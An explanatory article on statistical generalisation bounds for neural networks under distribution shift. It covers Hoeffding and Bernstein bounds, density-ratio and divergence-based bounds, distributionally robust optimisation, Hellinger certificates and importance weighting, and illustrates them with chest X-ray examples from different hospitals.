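# Generalisation bounds for neural networks when the samples and the inputs come from different distributions

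## What does a generalisation bound guarantee, and what does it assume about the data?

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a predictive model will do on new inputs. It limits, with a stated probability, how far the model's error on new inputs can exceed its measured error on a finite set of labelled samples. The simplest bounds do not depend on the model's inner workings, so they apply equally to a neural network and to a rule of thumb. However, the standard bounds assume that the samples and the new inputs come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when, for example, a hospital runs a classifier developed on another hospital's scans.

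### Risk and the generalisation gap

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a model f's prediction f(x) is for an input x with correct label y. Classification mostly uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Regression, which predicts a quantity, often uses the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The right choice depends on how mistakes affect the people who bear them. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire means losing a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm means a call-out that costs 2,000 kroner.

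The risk R(f) is the average loss over the whole distribution of labelled inputs. With the zero-one loss it is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n samples at hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The generalisation gap is the difference R(f) − R̂(f). When it is positive, the samples have made the model look better than it is.

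### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose training has finished, and n labelled samples remain that played no part in it. Each of them yields an independent loss between 0 and 1 whose average is R(f). Estimating the risk is now the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips, and Hoeffding's inequality answers it:

Pr( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

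|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

This bound applies to a fixed model. For n = 10,000 samples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(ln(40)/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the measured error is 5%, the true error lies between about 3.6% and 6.4% at that confidence level. Halving the margin requires four times as many samples.

The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set, because the model's risk is fixed. In up to one draw in twenty, the error measured on the test set will differ from that risk by more than 1.4 points, and this cannot be detected from the data.

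Hoeffding's inequality is also somewhat looser than necessary, because it uses only the range of the loss and ignores its variance. A model that errs 5% of the time produces losses that are nearly all zero, so their average varies less from sample to sample than the average of fair coin flips. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends computing the binomial distribution exactly instead. For 38 errors in 100 at 90% confidence, this narrows his interval from 0.26–0.50 to 0.30–0.47, and the advantage grows as the error approaches zero. For 500 errors in 10,000, the exact 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%.

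Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance more crudely. It bounds the probability of a deviation of ε or more by the variance of a single loss divided by nε². It requires only that the loss have finite variance, not an upper limit, which is useful when the samples are weighted because some weights may be very large.

### A model chosen by training

This calculation does not apply to the error a network makes on its own training data. It requires the losses to be independent draws with mean R(f), and they no longer are once training has picked f to suit the samples. Seldin gives the example of a classifier that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees n students drawn at random from 2n and may use any mapping from IDs to answers. Some mapping fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But at least half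 of the students are not in the sample, and for them its answers are no better than guesses, so its risk is at least 25%.

A uniform bound repairs this by covering every model in a class at once, and so whichever one training happens to select. For a class of M models the argument is short. Each model has a chance of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of getting a misleading estimate, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most M times that. Solving as before gives, for all M models together,

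|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

Choosing among M models widens the margin through the term ln M, which grows slowly. With 10,000 samples, choosing among a thousand models widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3, and choosing among a million widens it to 3.0. The model with the lowest empirical risk also has a true risk within twice the margin of the best in the class. The ln M term applies to a held-out set too if it is used to choose a model. A team that compares twenty finished networks on its 10,000 test samples and keeps the best should quote a margin of 1.8 points.

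For neural networks, this count is too large for the bound to be useful. A million parameters stored in 32 bits each give up to 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible networks, and the formula then allows a gap of about 33 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible error rate. If the parameters are real numbers, M is infinite and the formula does not apply. The lecture chapter *Generalization*, from a 2024 course on the theory of neural networks, makes the same point about almost any interesting class of functions, and replaces ln M with a measure of the class's complexity. For networks, such measures can depend on the sizes of the weights instead of their number.

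### A second hospital

Seldin states that all these results assume that the samples are independent draws from a distribution and that new inputs come from the same distribution. Langford lists independent draws as the only unverifiable assumption, but he implicitly assumes the same distribution for new inputs too, because he defines the true error as the error under the distribution that produced the samples.

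To drop it, one needs two names. Let Q be the sampling distribution, from which the n samples came, and P the input distribution, to which someone applies the model. The error a user cares about is R_P(f), the risk under P, and it differs from the measured error by two amounts:

R_P(f) − R̂(f) = [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R̂(f)].

Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the second bracket. The first bracket does not depend on n, so more samples from Q will not shrink it.

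The size of the drop in performance on a new distribution is partly an empirical question. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested each network at both sites. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. The NIH network scored 0.750 on new NIH scans and 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai scans and 0.717 on NIH scans. At a third site, in Indiana, neither network did significantly worse than at its training site, but this is weak evidence that performance holds up there, because Indiana had only 39 positive scans and the confidence intervals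 were about 0.16 wide.

AUC can also stay high when a classifier's decisions get much worse, because it measures how well the classifier ranks examples, while the zero-one loss counts wrong decisions. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, built classifiers for breast tissue slides on four large pre-trained pathology models and moved them to a second hospital without adaptation. The AUC for sorting slides into three classes fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 to 0.82–0.86. But at a triage threshold fixed on the original data, specificity, the share of benign slides correctly let through, dropped from 0.48–0.53 to 0.00–0.07. Benign slides scored higher at the new hospital, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to differences in how the hospitals acquire their images.

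### Three ways for P and Q to differ

Under covariate shift, the training and test inputs have different distributions, but the relation between input and label is the same. For example, a given scan has the same probability of showing pneumonia wherever it was taken. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit the formulation to Shimodaira in 2000. In medical imaging, differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations cause the shift, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

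In label shift, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. This changes the probability of a label given an input. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 1.2% of the NIH scans showed pneumonia, compared with 34.2% of those at Mount Sinai. If a shadow on the lung were ten times as common in scans with pneumonia as in scans without, then by Bayes' rule a scan with the shadow would show pneumonia with a probability of about 11% at the NIH and 84% at Mount Sinai.

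The relation between inputs and labels can also change, which is called concept shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines that assign a different label to a patient with the same features.

Real cases mix all of these shifts. Mount Sinai's patients were on average sixteen years older than those at the NIH, pneumonia was far more common among them, and their labels came from a text classifier fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports, whereas the NIH had used a rule-based system. No theorem about covariate shift alone covers that combination. Covariate shift is still the main case from here on, because samples from Q are most directly useful for P when their labels are still right and only their proportions are wrong.

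### Measuring the mismatch

The density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is how many times as common an input is under P as under Q. Its average under Q is the sum of Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) over all inputs, which equals the sum of P(x), or 1. This requires overlap, which means that every input possible under P is also possible under Q.

The second moment of the weights, d₂, is the average of w² under Q. Because w has mean 1, its variance under Q is d₂ − 1, which is called the chi-squared divergence. So d₂ equals 1 when P and Q agree and exceeds 1 otherwise. Some authors write d₂ as the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out this identity.

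For example, let region A contain the scans of younger patients and region B those of older ones. Q puts 90% of its scans in A and 10% in B, while P puts half in each. The ratio P/Q is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 on A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 on B. Its mean under Q is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, as it should be, and the mean of its square, d₂, is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.8. If Q put only 1% of its scans in B, d₂ would be about 25, and if it put 0.1% there, about 250.

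A model that errs on 5% of inputs from Q could make no errors on A and err on 50% of inputs from B, in which case its risk under P is 25%. About a thousand of the samples come from B, enough to reveal the errors there, but the plain average gives them too little weight. Importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by w, corrects this but requires more samples.

The size of a function also depends on the distribution its inputs come from. The L2 norm of a function g under P is the square root of the average of g(x)² over inputs x drawn from P. The variance of g under P is that average of squares minus the square of the average of g, so it measures only how much g varies around its average. If g is 0.1 on A and 1 on B, its norm is 0.33 under Q and 0.71 under P, and its variance is 0.07 under Q and 0.20 under P. Here g can be the loss or the network's output, and the norm and variance of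 the output limit how large the mismatch error can be.

Now suppose Q gives B zero probability, so all 10,000 samples come from younger patients. Overlap fails, w has no finite value on B, and d₂ is infinite. If the measured error is 5%, Hoeffding's inequality still places the error on A between 3.6% and 6.4%. But the risk under P is half the error on A plus half the error on B, and the samples give no information about the error on B. The risk under P could therefore be anything from 1.8% to 53.2%. A billion samples from Q would narrow this only to between 2.5% and 52.5%. Narrowing it further would require an assumption about how the model and the labels behave on B.

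d₂ can be infinite even when every input is possible under both P and Q. This happens, for example, when both are bell curves with the same centre, Q has variance 1 and P has variance 2 or more. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists a finite d₂ as a condition for an importance-weighted classifier to converge.

The hospital scans come close to this. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a scan came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. Let Q be the distribution of NIH scans, P the distribution of Mount Sinai scans, and C the set of scans that the network assigns to Mount Sinai. Then P(C) is about 0.9998 and Q(C) is at most about 0.0005. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d₂ is at least P(C)²/Q(C), or roughly 1,800. This estimate is rough because it rests on only twelve NIH errors, but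 by the usual formula, n/d₂, 10,000 NIH scans would be equivalent to at most five or six from Mount Sinai. Some of the features that identify a hospital, such as the laterality labels on its films, have no bearing on pneumonia, but they still affect the density ratio of whole images.

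## How do the norm and variance of a network's output bound its error on inputs from another distribution?

The sampling error and the mismatch error are easiest to compare as squared errors. Let g be the network's loss on a labelled input or, in regression, its output minus the true value. Write E_P g and E_Q g for the averages of g under P and Q, and ĝ for its average over the n samples. As an estimate of E_P g, ĝ has a mean squared error of

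E(ĝ − E_P g)² = Var_Q(g)/n + (E_P g − E_Q g)².

The first term is the sampling noise, and the second is the square of the mismatch bias. The earlier model errs on half of the scans in region B (the older patients) and on none in region A. Its loss has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 under Q, and the bias is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. With two samples, the noise term is already smaller than the squared bias. With 10,000 samples, the typical noise is 0.2 percentage points, but the bias is still 20 percentage points.

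If we use the plain average instead of weighting the samples, we have to bound this bias, which requires some knowledge of how far apart P and Q are and how much g varies.

### The variance bound

The density ratio w turns averages under P into averages under Q, because E_P g = E_Q[w·g]. Subtracting E_Q g from both sides gives

E_P g − E_Q g = E_Q[(w − 1)·g].

Since w averages 1 under Q, w − 1 averages 0, so subtracting a constant from g leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Choose E_Q g as the constant:

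E_P g − E_Q g = E_Q[(w − 1)(g − E_Q g)].

This is the covariance of w and g under Q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and that of g − E_Q g is the standard deviation of g. Therefore

|E_P g − E_Q g| ≤ √(d₂ − 1) · √Var_Q(g).

The first factor depends only on the two distributions, and the second only on how the network behaves under Q. The bias equals this product times the correlation between w and g, so the bound treats that correlation as perfect. A network whose error is the same on every input has no mismatch bias. For example, if a network overestimates every temperature by 3 degrees, its error has norm 3 and variance 0, and it will overestimate by 3 degrees under any P. The norm of g alone also gives a bound, because the variance never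 exceeds the mean square, but that bound may be much looser.

This inequality doesn't involve samples, so it holds for every network at once, including one selected by training. Samples are needed only to estimate E_Q g and Var_Q(g).

In the example, d₂ − 1 is 1.78 and the standard deviation of the loss is 0.218, so the bias is at most 0.29 and the risk under P is at most 34%. The true risk is 25%. The bound is loose because the loss varies within region B, where w is constant, and this variation increases the variance but not the covariance. Replacing each loss with its average over the region (0 on A and 0.5 on B) reduces the variance from 0.0475 to 0.0225 and the bound on the bias to exactly 0.20. Under any covariate shift, each loss can similarly be replaced with the average loss at its input. But real datasets rarely contain more than one label per input, so that average usually cannot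 be observed directly.

### Total variation

If d₂ is infinite, the variance bound gives nothing. For a loss between 0 and M there is an alternative, which uses the total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Where w is above 1, (w − 1)·g is at most M(w − 1). Elsewhere it is at most 0. The average under Q of the positive part of w − 1 is the probability under P that w exceeds 1 minus the same probability under Q, and no other event has a larger difference. So

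E_P g − E_Q g ≤ M · TV(P, Q).

P and Q differ most on region B, which has probability 0.5 under P and 0.1 under Q, so the total variation distance is 0.4 and the bound on the risk is 45%. This is looser than the variance bound, but it also holds without overlap. If Q gives region B zero probability, the distance is 0.5, and a model with a 5% error under Q has an error of at most 55% under P. The exact maximum in that case is 52.5%.

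Total variation does not account for how good the model already is, so its bound would stay at 40% even as the error under Q fell to zero. The variance bound would fall to zero with the error, as it should, because under overlap a model that makes no errors on inputs from Q also makes none on inputs from P.

If the loss g is non-negative and w has a finite maximum, sup w, a simpler bound is E_P g ≤ sup w × E_Q g. In the example, sup w is 5 and the risk under Q is 5%, so the bound is 25%, which is exactly the risk under P. The same bound applies to a clinic whose patients all come from one subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a fifth of Q, then w is at most 5, and the model's error at the clinic is at most five times its error under Q.

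### Squared errors

Regression usually calls for a bound on the mean square of g under P, which is the square of its L2 norm. Replacing g by g² in the identity E_P g = E_Q[w·g] gives two ways to move a norm from Q to P:

E_P g² = E_Q[w·g²] ≤ sup w · E_Q g²,

E_P g² ≤ √d₂ · √(E_Q g⁴).

The second bound follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. It works for an unbounded w, but it needs the fourth moment of g, which is much more sensitive to rare large errors than the mean square is. Suppose one network is off by 1 on every input, and another is off by 10 on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest. Both have a mean square of 1 under Q. The square root of the fourth moment is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, so with d₂ = 2.8 the bounds on their mean squares under P are 1.7 and 17. The second network's bound should be larger because P could concentrate on the inputs where that network fails.

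The earlier function, which equals 0.1 on region A and 1 on region B, has a mean square of 0.109 under Q and 0.505 under P. The upper bound on the mean square under P is 0.545 using sup w and 0.527 using the fourth moment.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a similar step. The method approximates a network with a polynomial that is accurate only for inputs within a certain region. The proof bounds the squared error outside the region by the square root of the output's fourth moment times the square root of the probability that a test input lands there. Clipping the outputs at ±M keeps the fourth moment at most M⁴, and the learning algorithm tests moments of the test inputs to confirm that few of them fall outside the region.

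### Two bell curves

Gaussian distributions allow an exact comparison. Let Q be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let P be Q shifted by μ. Then w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), and the average of its square under Q is d₂ = exp(μ²). The total variation distance is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls within μ/2 of zero. A classifier with a 5% error under Q has the following limits on its error under P.

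| μ | d₂ | Variance bound | Total variation bound | Worst classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 17% | 25% | 13% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 34% | 43% | 26% |
| 2 | 54.6 | vacuous (165%) | 73% | 64% |

The last column gives the highest error under this P that any classifier with a 5% error under Q can have. The worst such classifier is wrong on every input above 1.645, where w is largest. Compared with this worst case, both bounds are moderately loose at small shifts. At μ = 2, the worst-case error is already so high that even a perfect bound would be of little use.

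The variance bound tightens far more than the total variation bound when the classifier is more accurate. If its error under Q is 0.5% and μ = 1, the variance bound is just under 10%, while the total variation bound is 39%. Total variation can give the better bound when P is wider than Q. If P has the same centre as Q but twice the variance, d₂ is infinite and the variance bound gives no limit. The total variation distance is 0.17, so a classifier with 5% error under Q has at most 22% error under P.

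Cortes, Mansour and Mohri use shifted Gaussians in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* to show that w can be unbounded even when P and Q have equal variances. For μ above 0, exp(μx − μ²/2) grows without limit as x increases, so bounds that depend on sup w are infinite in every row of the table. They also note that the Rényi divergence adds over independent dimensions. This means d₂ multiplies over them, because w is a product of one ratio per dimension and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

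Suppose that an image has 784 independent pixels and that P moves each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The d₂ of each pixel is 1.01, but the d₂ of the whole image is exp(7.84), or about 2,500, which makes the variance bound vacuous. The actual error can also be large, because the 784 small shifts are equivalent to a single shift of 2.8 standard deviations along the image's diagonal. A classifier whose mistakes lie furthest along that diagonal would go from a 5% error to 88%. If the mistakes depended on only one pixel, the d₂ of that pixel would be enough and the error would be at most 7.2%, but one has to know what the mistakes depend on to use that smaller d₂.

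The chest X-rays seem to be a similar case. The two hospitals' scans have a d₂ of at least roughly 1,800 and a total variation distance above 0.999, so neither bound rules out any error rate. Yet the NIH network's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai. Its mistakes must have been only weakly correlated with the features that distinguish the hospitals, which neither bound takes into account.

### The worst distribution at a given distance

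Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality only when the two factors are proportional, so the variance bound is exact only if w − 1 is a multiple of g − E_Q g. Given a network and a value of d₂, one can try to construct a P with this property by setting

w = 1 + √(d₂ − 1) · (g − E_Q g) / √Var_Q(g).

If the error rate under Q is 5% and d₂ = 2.72, misclassified inputs are 6.7 times as common under this P as under Q, and correctly classified inputs are 0.7 times as common. The error rate under P is then 34%, the maximum the bound allows. Under the shifted Gaussian with the same d₂, the error rate could be at most 26%, because that distribution's density ratio has a different shape.

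The construction works only while w is non-negative everywhere, because probabilities cannot be negative. With a 5% error rate, it works up to d₂ = 20, where P consists entirely of misclassified inputs. So for the zero-one loss, no better bound exists that uses only d₂ and the error rate. Improving the bound requires more information about P or about which inputs the network misclassifies.

Distributionally robust optimisation makes direct use of such worst cases. It trains a model to minimise its highest average loss over all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, take the sample itself as the reference and let the distance shrink in proportion to 1/n. In their notation the chi-squared divergence carries an extra factor of ½, and its limit is ρ/n. They prove that for a bounded loss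 the worst average is at most

ĝ + √(2ρs²/n),

where s² is the variance of the losses in the sample, and that it equals this expression when the losses vary enough for the weights to stay non-negative. When they do not, the shortfall is at most 2Mρ/n. This is the variance bound again, with 2ρ/n in place of d₂ − 1. Its purpose there is to guard against sampling noise, not against a new hospital, because the set of distributions shrinks to a point as n grows. The result matters for training because a penalty on the standard deviation is in general not convex and so hard to minimise, whereas the worst average is convex whenever the loss is. Neural networks do not get this benefit, since their losses are not convex in the weights. In classification experiments with convex losses, the robust models did better on rare classes at a small cost on common ones.

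To protect against a real shift, the distance has to stay fixed as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this case and give an exact formula for the worst average. For the chi-squared divergence, in the notation used here, it is the minimum over all thresholds η of

η + √d₂ · √(E_Q[(g − η)₊²]),

where (g − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. That no P can do worse is a short argument. The average of g under P is at most η plus the average excess over η, and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the average excess. If one drops the restriction to positive excesses, the best η gives back the variance bound, so the formula is never looser. For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1 with d₂ = 2.72, the variance bound is 0.88 and the exact worst case 0.84. At d₂ = 54.6 the variance bound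 is 2.6, which is vacuous, and the worst case is 0.99.

Only losses above η count in the formula, so such training improves the model on its hardest inputs. However, it can converge more slowly than ordinary training as the number of samples n grows. For the chi-squared divergence, the worst-case risk of the trained model approaches the best attainable at a rate of about 1/√n, as in ordinary training. Divergences that penalise large density ratios less allow more distributions, and the rate is slower, for example about 1/∛n when the penalty grows like w to the power 1.5. Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can do substantially better.

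They also tested the idea on 100 simulated training points by rotating the rule that assigned the labels. Ordinary training had the lowest loss without rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest loss under large rotations. This is encouraging, but the experiment tests concept shift rather than covariate shift, because rotating the labelling rule changes the relation between input and label. The theory also gives no guarantee when the rotated distribution lies outside the chosen distance.

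### A certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the same quantities to compute a certificate, which is a guarantee for one trained network. They measure the mismatch by the Hellinger distance H, where H² is half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all inputs x. H ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap, so it is finite even when d₂ is infinite.

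Their argument is geometric. Treat the values √Q(x) as the coordinates of a vector. Its length is 1, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the cosine of the angle φ between the vectors for P and Q is 1 − H². Now split the coordinates into correctly classified and misclassified inputs. If the error rate under Q is ε, the vector for Q makes an angle θ with the space of correctly classified inputs, where sin²θ = ε. Turning the vector by φ can raise this angle to at most θ + φ. As long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, the error under P is therefore at most

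sin²(θ + φ).

For ε = 5%, θ is about 13 degrees. Shifting a Gaussian by one standard deviation rotates the vector by another 28 degrees, and sin²(41°) is 43%. Expanding the expression gives Weber and colleagues' bound for the zero-one loss. For other losses, they need the mean, the variance and the maximum M, and derive the bound from the fact that a matrix of inner products cannot have a negative determinant.

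For the three Gaussian shifts, the certificate gives 21%, 43% and 83%. This is looser than the variance bound at μ = 0.5 and 1, and looser than the total variation bound at μ = 2. For the wider Gaussian it gives 20%, the tightest of the three bounds. At very small distances it approaches the variance bound, because the chi-squared divergence is then about 8H². The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a more general result, that for a whole family of divergences, robustness over small distances is equivalent to adding a variance penalty.

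The certificate's main advantage is that it treats the network as a black box. Weber and colleagues computed it at 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, and for the language models BERT and DeBERTa on text datasets. They report the first non-vacuous guarantees of this kind at ImageNet scale. Methods that use a network's Lipschitz constant, such as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), require a limit on how sharply its output can change. In a comparison on synthetic data, two earlier certificates of that type loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

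Weber and colleagues compared the certificates with actual errors by generating 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of an image dataset and a set of Yelp reviews. All the measured errors fell within the certified limits, but with a clear gap. Random changes seldom produce the worst case, and a certificate for every distribution within a distance H also covers many that no change in class proportions could produce.

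The certificate was much tighter in a second experiment. Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour revealed the class in training, then tested on a mixture containing a share γ of training images and a share 1 − γ of images with the colours swapped. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets every training image right and every swapped image wrong, so its error is 1 − γ. The Hellinger distance between the mixture and the training distribution satisfies (1 − H²)² = γ, and with ε = 0 the certificate is also 1 − γ. The two match because the test was designed so that the shift falls exactly on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The experiment does show that the certificate's worst case can occur under covariate shift.

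The certificate holds only for a distribution P within a stated Hellinger distance H, which someone has to supply. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating H from data is largely an open problem for realistic inputs. In practice, the result is a curve of guaranteed error against H, and nobody can say with confidence where a new hospital lies on it.

Later work narrows the set of distributions or changes what counts as a sample. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers only distributions in which each label has the same frequency in every protected group. It splits the data by group and label and bounds each part, which gave non-trivial guarantees on six datasets. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) extends guarantees under shift to language models that retrieve documents before answering, for any risk measure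 with a fixed upper limit. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) treats institutions or devices as the samples. Its guarantee covers the average loss over a new population of them, and the statistical error shrinks only if both their number and the data from each grow.

Combining limits on several divergences can also tighten such a certificate. Each divergence permits some distributions that another excludes, so fewer distributions satisfy all the limits, and the model's worst-case error over them is no higher than under any single limit. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) applies this to models trained on maliciously altered data.

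### Estimating the variance

The variance of g under Q, like its mean, has to be estimated from samples. With the zero-one loss, this loosens the bound only slightly, because the variance is ε(1 − ε) and an upper limit on ε also gives one on the variance. For 500 errors in 10,000 held-out samples, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for ε was 5.4%. Using 5.4% instead of 5% raises the variance bound at μ = 1 from 34% to 35%.

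Other losses need a separate estimate of the variance. Weber and colleagues bound the mean with Hoeffding's inequality and the standard deviation with a result of Maurer and Pontil. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean is within its limit and the standard deviation exceeds its sample value by at most M·√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). With M = 1, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.016 for the mean and 0.033 for the standard deviation. For a loss with sample mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.218, these margins raise the bound at μ = 1 from 34% to 39%. With 2,000 samples, the number of Yelp reviews in their test set, the margin for the standard deviation would be 0.073. The bound multiplies this margin by √(d₂ − 1), so uncertainty about the variance matters most when the mismatch is large.

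Both margins require a known maximum M. A squared error may have no maximum, and then the sample variance can be badly misleading. Suppose that g is 100 on one input in 100,000 and zero on all others. Its variance under Q is 0.1, but about nine in ten samples of 10,000 inputs will contain no input where g is 100, and their variance will be zero. Clipping the network's outputs and knowing the range of the labels would give an M, but here M would be at least 100. With 10,000 inputs, the margin for the standard deviation would then be more than 3, about ten times the standard deviation itself.

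## What does importance weighting repair, and at what cost in samples?

Importance weighting removes the mismatch bias instead of bounding it. Its estimate of the risk is the average of the weighted losses:

R̂_w(f) = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ)·gᵢ.

Here gᵢ ∈ [0, 1] is the loss on sample i. Because E_Q[w·g] = E_P g, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over draws of the n samples is exactly the risk under P. This holds for every n if P and Q overlap, the model was trained without the samples, and w is known exactly. In general, the weights must be ratios of the probabilities of input-label pairs, but under covariate shift the conditional probabilities of the labels cancel, so the weights depend only on the inputs.

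In the hospital example, 10,000 samples contain about 500 errors, all on older patients (region B), whose scans have weight 5. The plain average error is 5%, but the weighted average is 5 × 500/10,000 = 25%, which is the risk under P.

Survey statisticians already used such weights when *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied them to covariate shift. Shimodaira weights the samples when fitting a model, not only when testing it. If no model in the family matches the true relation between input and label, the best fit under Q can differ from the best fit under P, and the density ratio is the optimal weight for large n. If the family contains the true relation, unweighted fitting is optimal for large n. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

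### The variance of the weighted average

The weighted losses are independent, so the variance of their average is the variance of one of them divided by n:

Var(R̂_w) = (E_Q[w²g²] − (E_P g)²)/n.

The first term also equals E_P[w·g²], so the variance is large when the model makes its errors on inputs with large weights. In the example, E_Q[w²g²] is 0.1 × 0.5 × 25 = 1.25. With 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 10,000 samples from P itself. This increase is small compared with the 20-point bias that weighting removes. With 29 or more samples, the weighted estimate has a lower mean squared error than the unweighted one.

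The number of samples that weighting needs rises quickly as B becomes rarer under Q. If B makes up 1% of Q, its scans have weight 50 and the estimate's standard deviation is 3.5 points. The sample then contains 100 scans from B, give or take 10. This variation moves the estimate by about 2.5 points, and chance variation in the model's error rate on these scans moves it by another 2.5. The two are independent, so they combine to 3.5. Weighting now needs 208 samples to beat the plain average.

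### Effective sample size

A common summary of this cost treats the weights as fixed numbers and the losses as independent with the same variance σ². The average Σwᵢgᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance σ²·Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², which is also the variance of a plain average of

n_e = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ²

samples. Owen (2018), in the lecture *Monte Carlo*, credits this formula for the effective sample size to Kong and to Evans and Swartz. It gives n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample carries all the weight. For large n, the average weight is close to 1 and the average squared weight is close to d₂, so n_e is close to n/d₂. When B makes up 10% of Q, 10,000 samples therefore count as about 3,600, and when it makes up 1%, as about 400.

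Owen questions treating the weights as fixed, because the loss and the weight depend on the same input. This dependence can have a large effect. For the model that errs on half of B, 10,000 samples from the Q with 10% in B estimate the risk only as precisely as about 1,600 from P. A model that errs on half of A and never on B also has a risk of 25%, but the same samples estimate its risk as precisely as about 24,500 from P, because Q contains more of the scans on which the model's loss varies. Some methods choose Q to get this advantage.

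The weights can also concentrate on very few samples. Owen simulated a software project with ten tasks to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70 days. To make long delays common, he drew each task's duration from a distribution with four times the real mean. The 10,000 weighted runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the weight. The task durations are exponentially distributed, so each has a d₂ of 16/7, or about 2.3. Because d₂ multiplies over independent dimensions, it reaches about 3,900 over the ten tasks.

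A small n_e reliably indicates a problem, but a problem can also exist when n_e is large. Suppose that B makes up 0.5% of scans from P but only one in a million scans from Q. The weight on B is then 5,000, d₂ is 26, and for n = 10,000, n/d₂ is about 385. Yet 99% of samples of that size contain no scan from B, so all their weights are equal and n_e is 10,000.

### Guarantees when the weights have a maximum

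Write M for the largest weight, so that the weighted losses lie between 0 and M. Cortes and colleagues begin with Hoeffding's inequality, which for one fixed model gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_P(f) − R̂_w(f)| ≤ M · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Keeping the same margin as without a shift would therefore take M² times as many samples, or 2,500 times as many when M is 50. This is wasteful, because only 1% of the samples have a weight of 50.

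Bernstein's inequality takes account of this by using the variance as well as the maximum. Since g is at most 1, E_Q[w²g²] is at most d₂, and Cortes and colleagues obtain

R_P(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √( 2d₂·ln(1/δ)/n ).

The maximum weight now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. The table gives the margins in percentage points for n = 10,000 and 95% confidence. It uses the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), to make the comparison fair.

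| Share of B in Q | M | d₂ | n/d₂ | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
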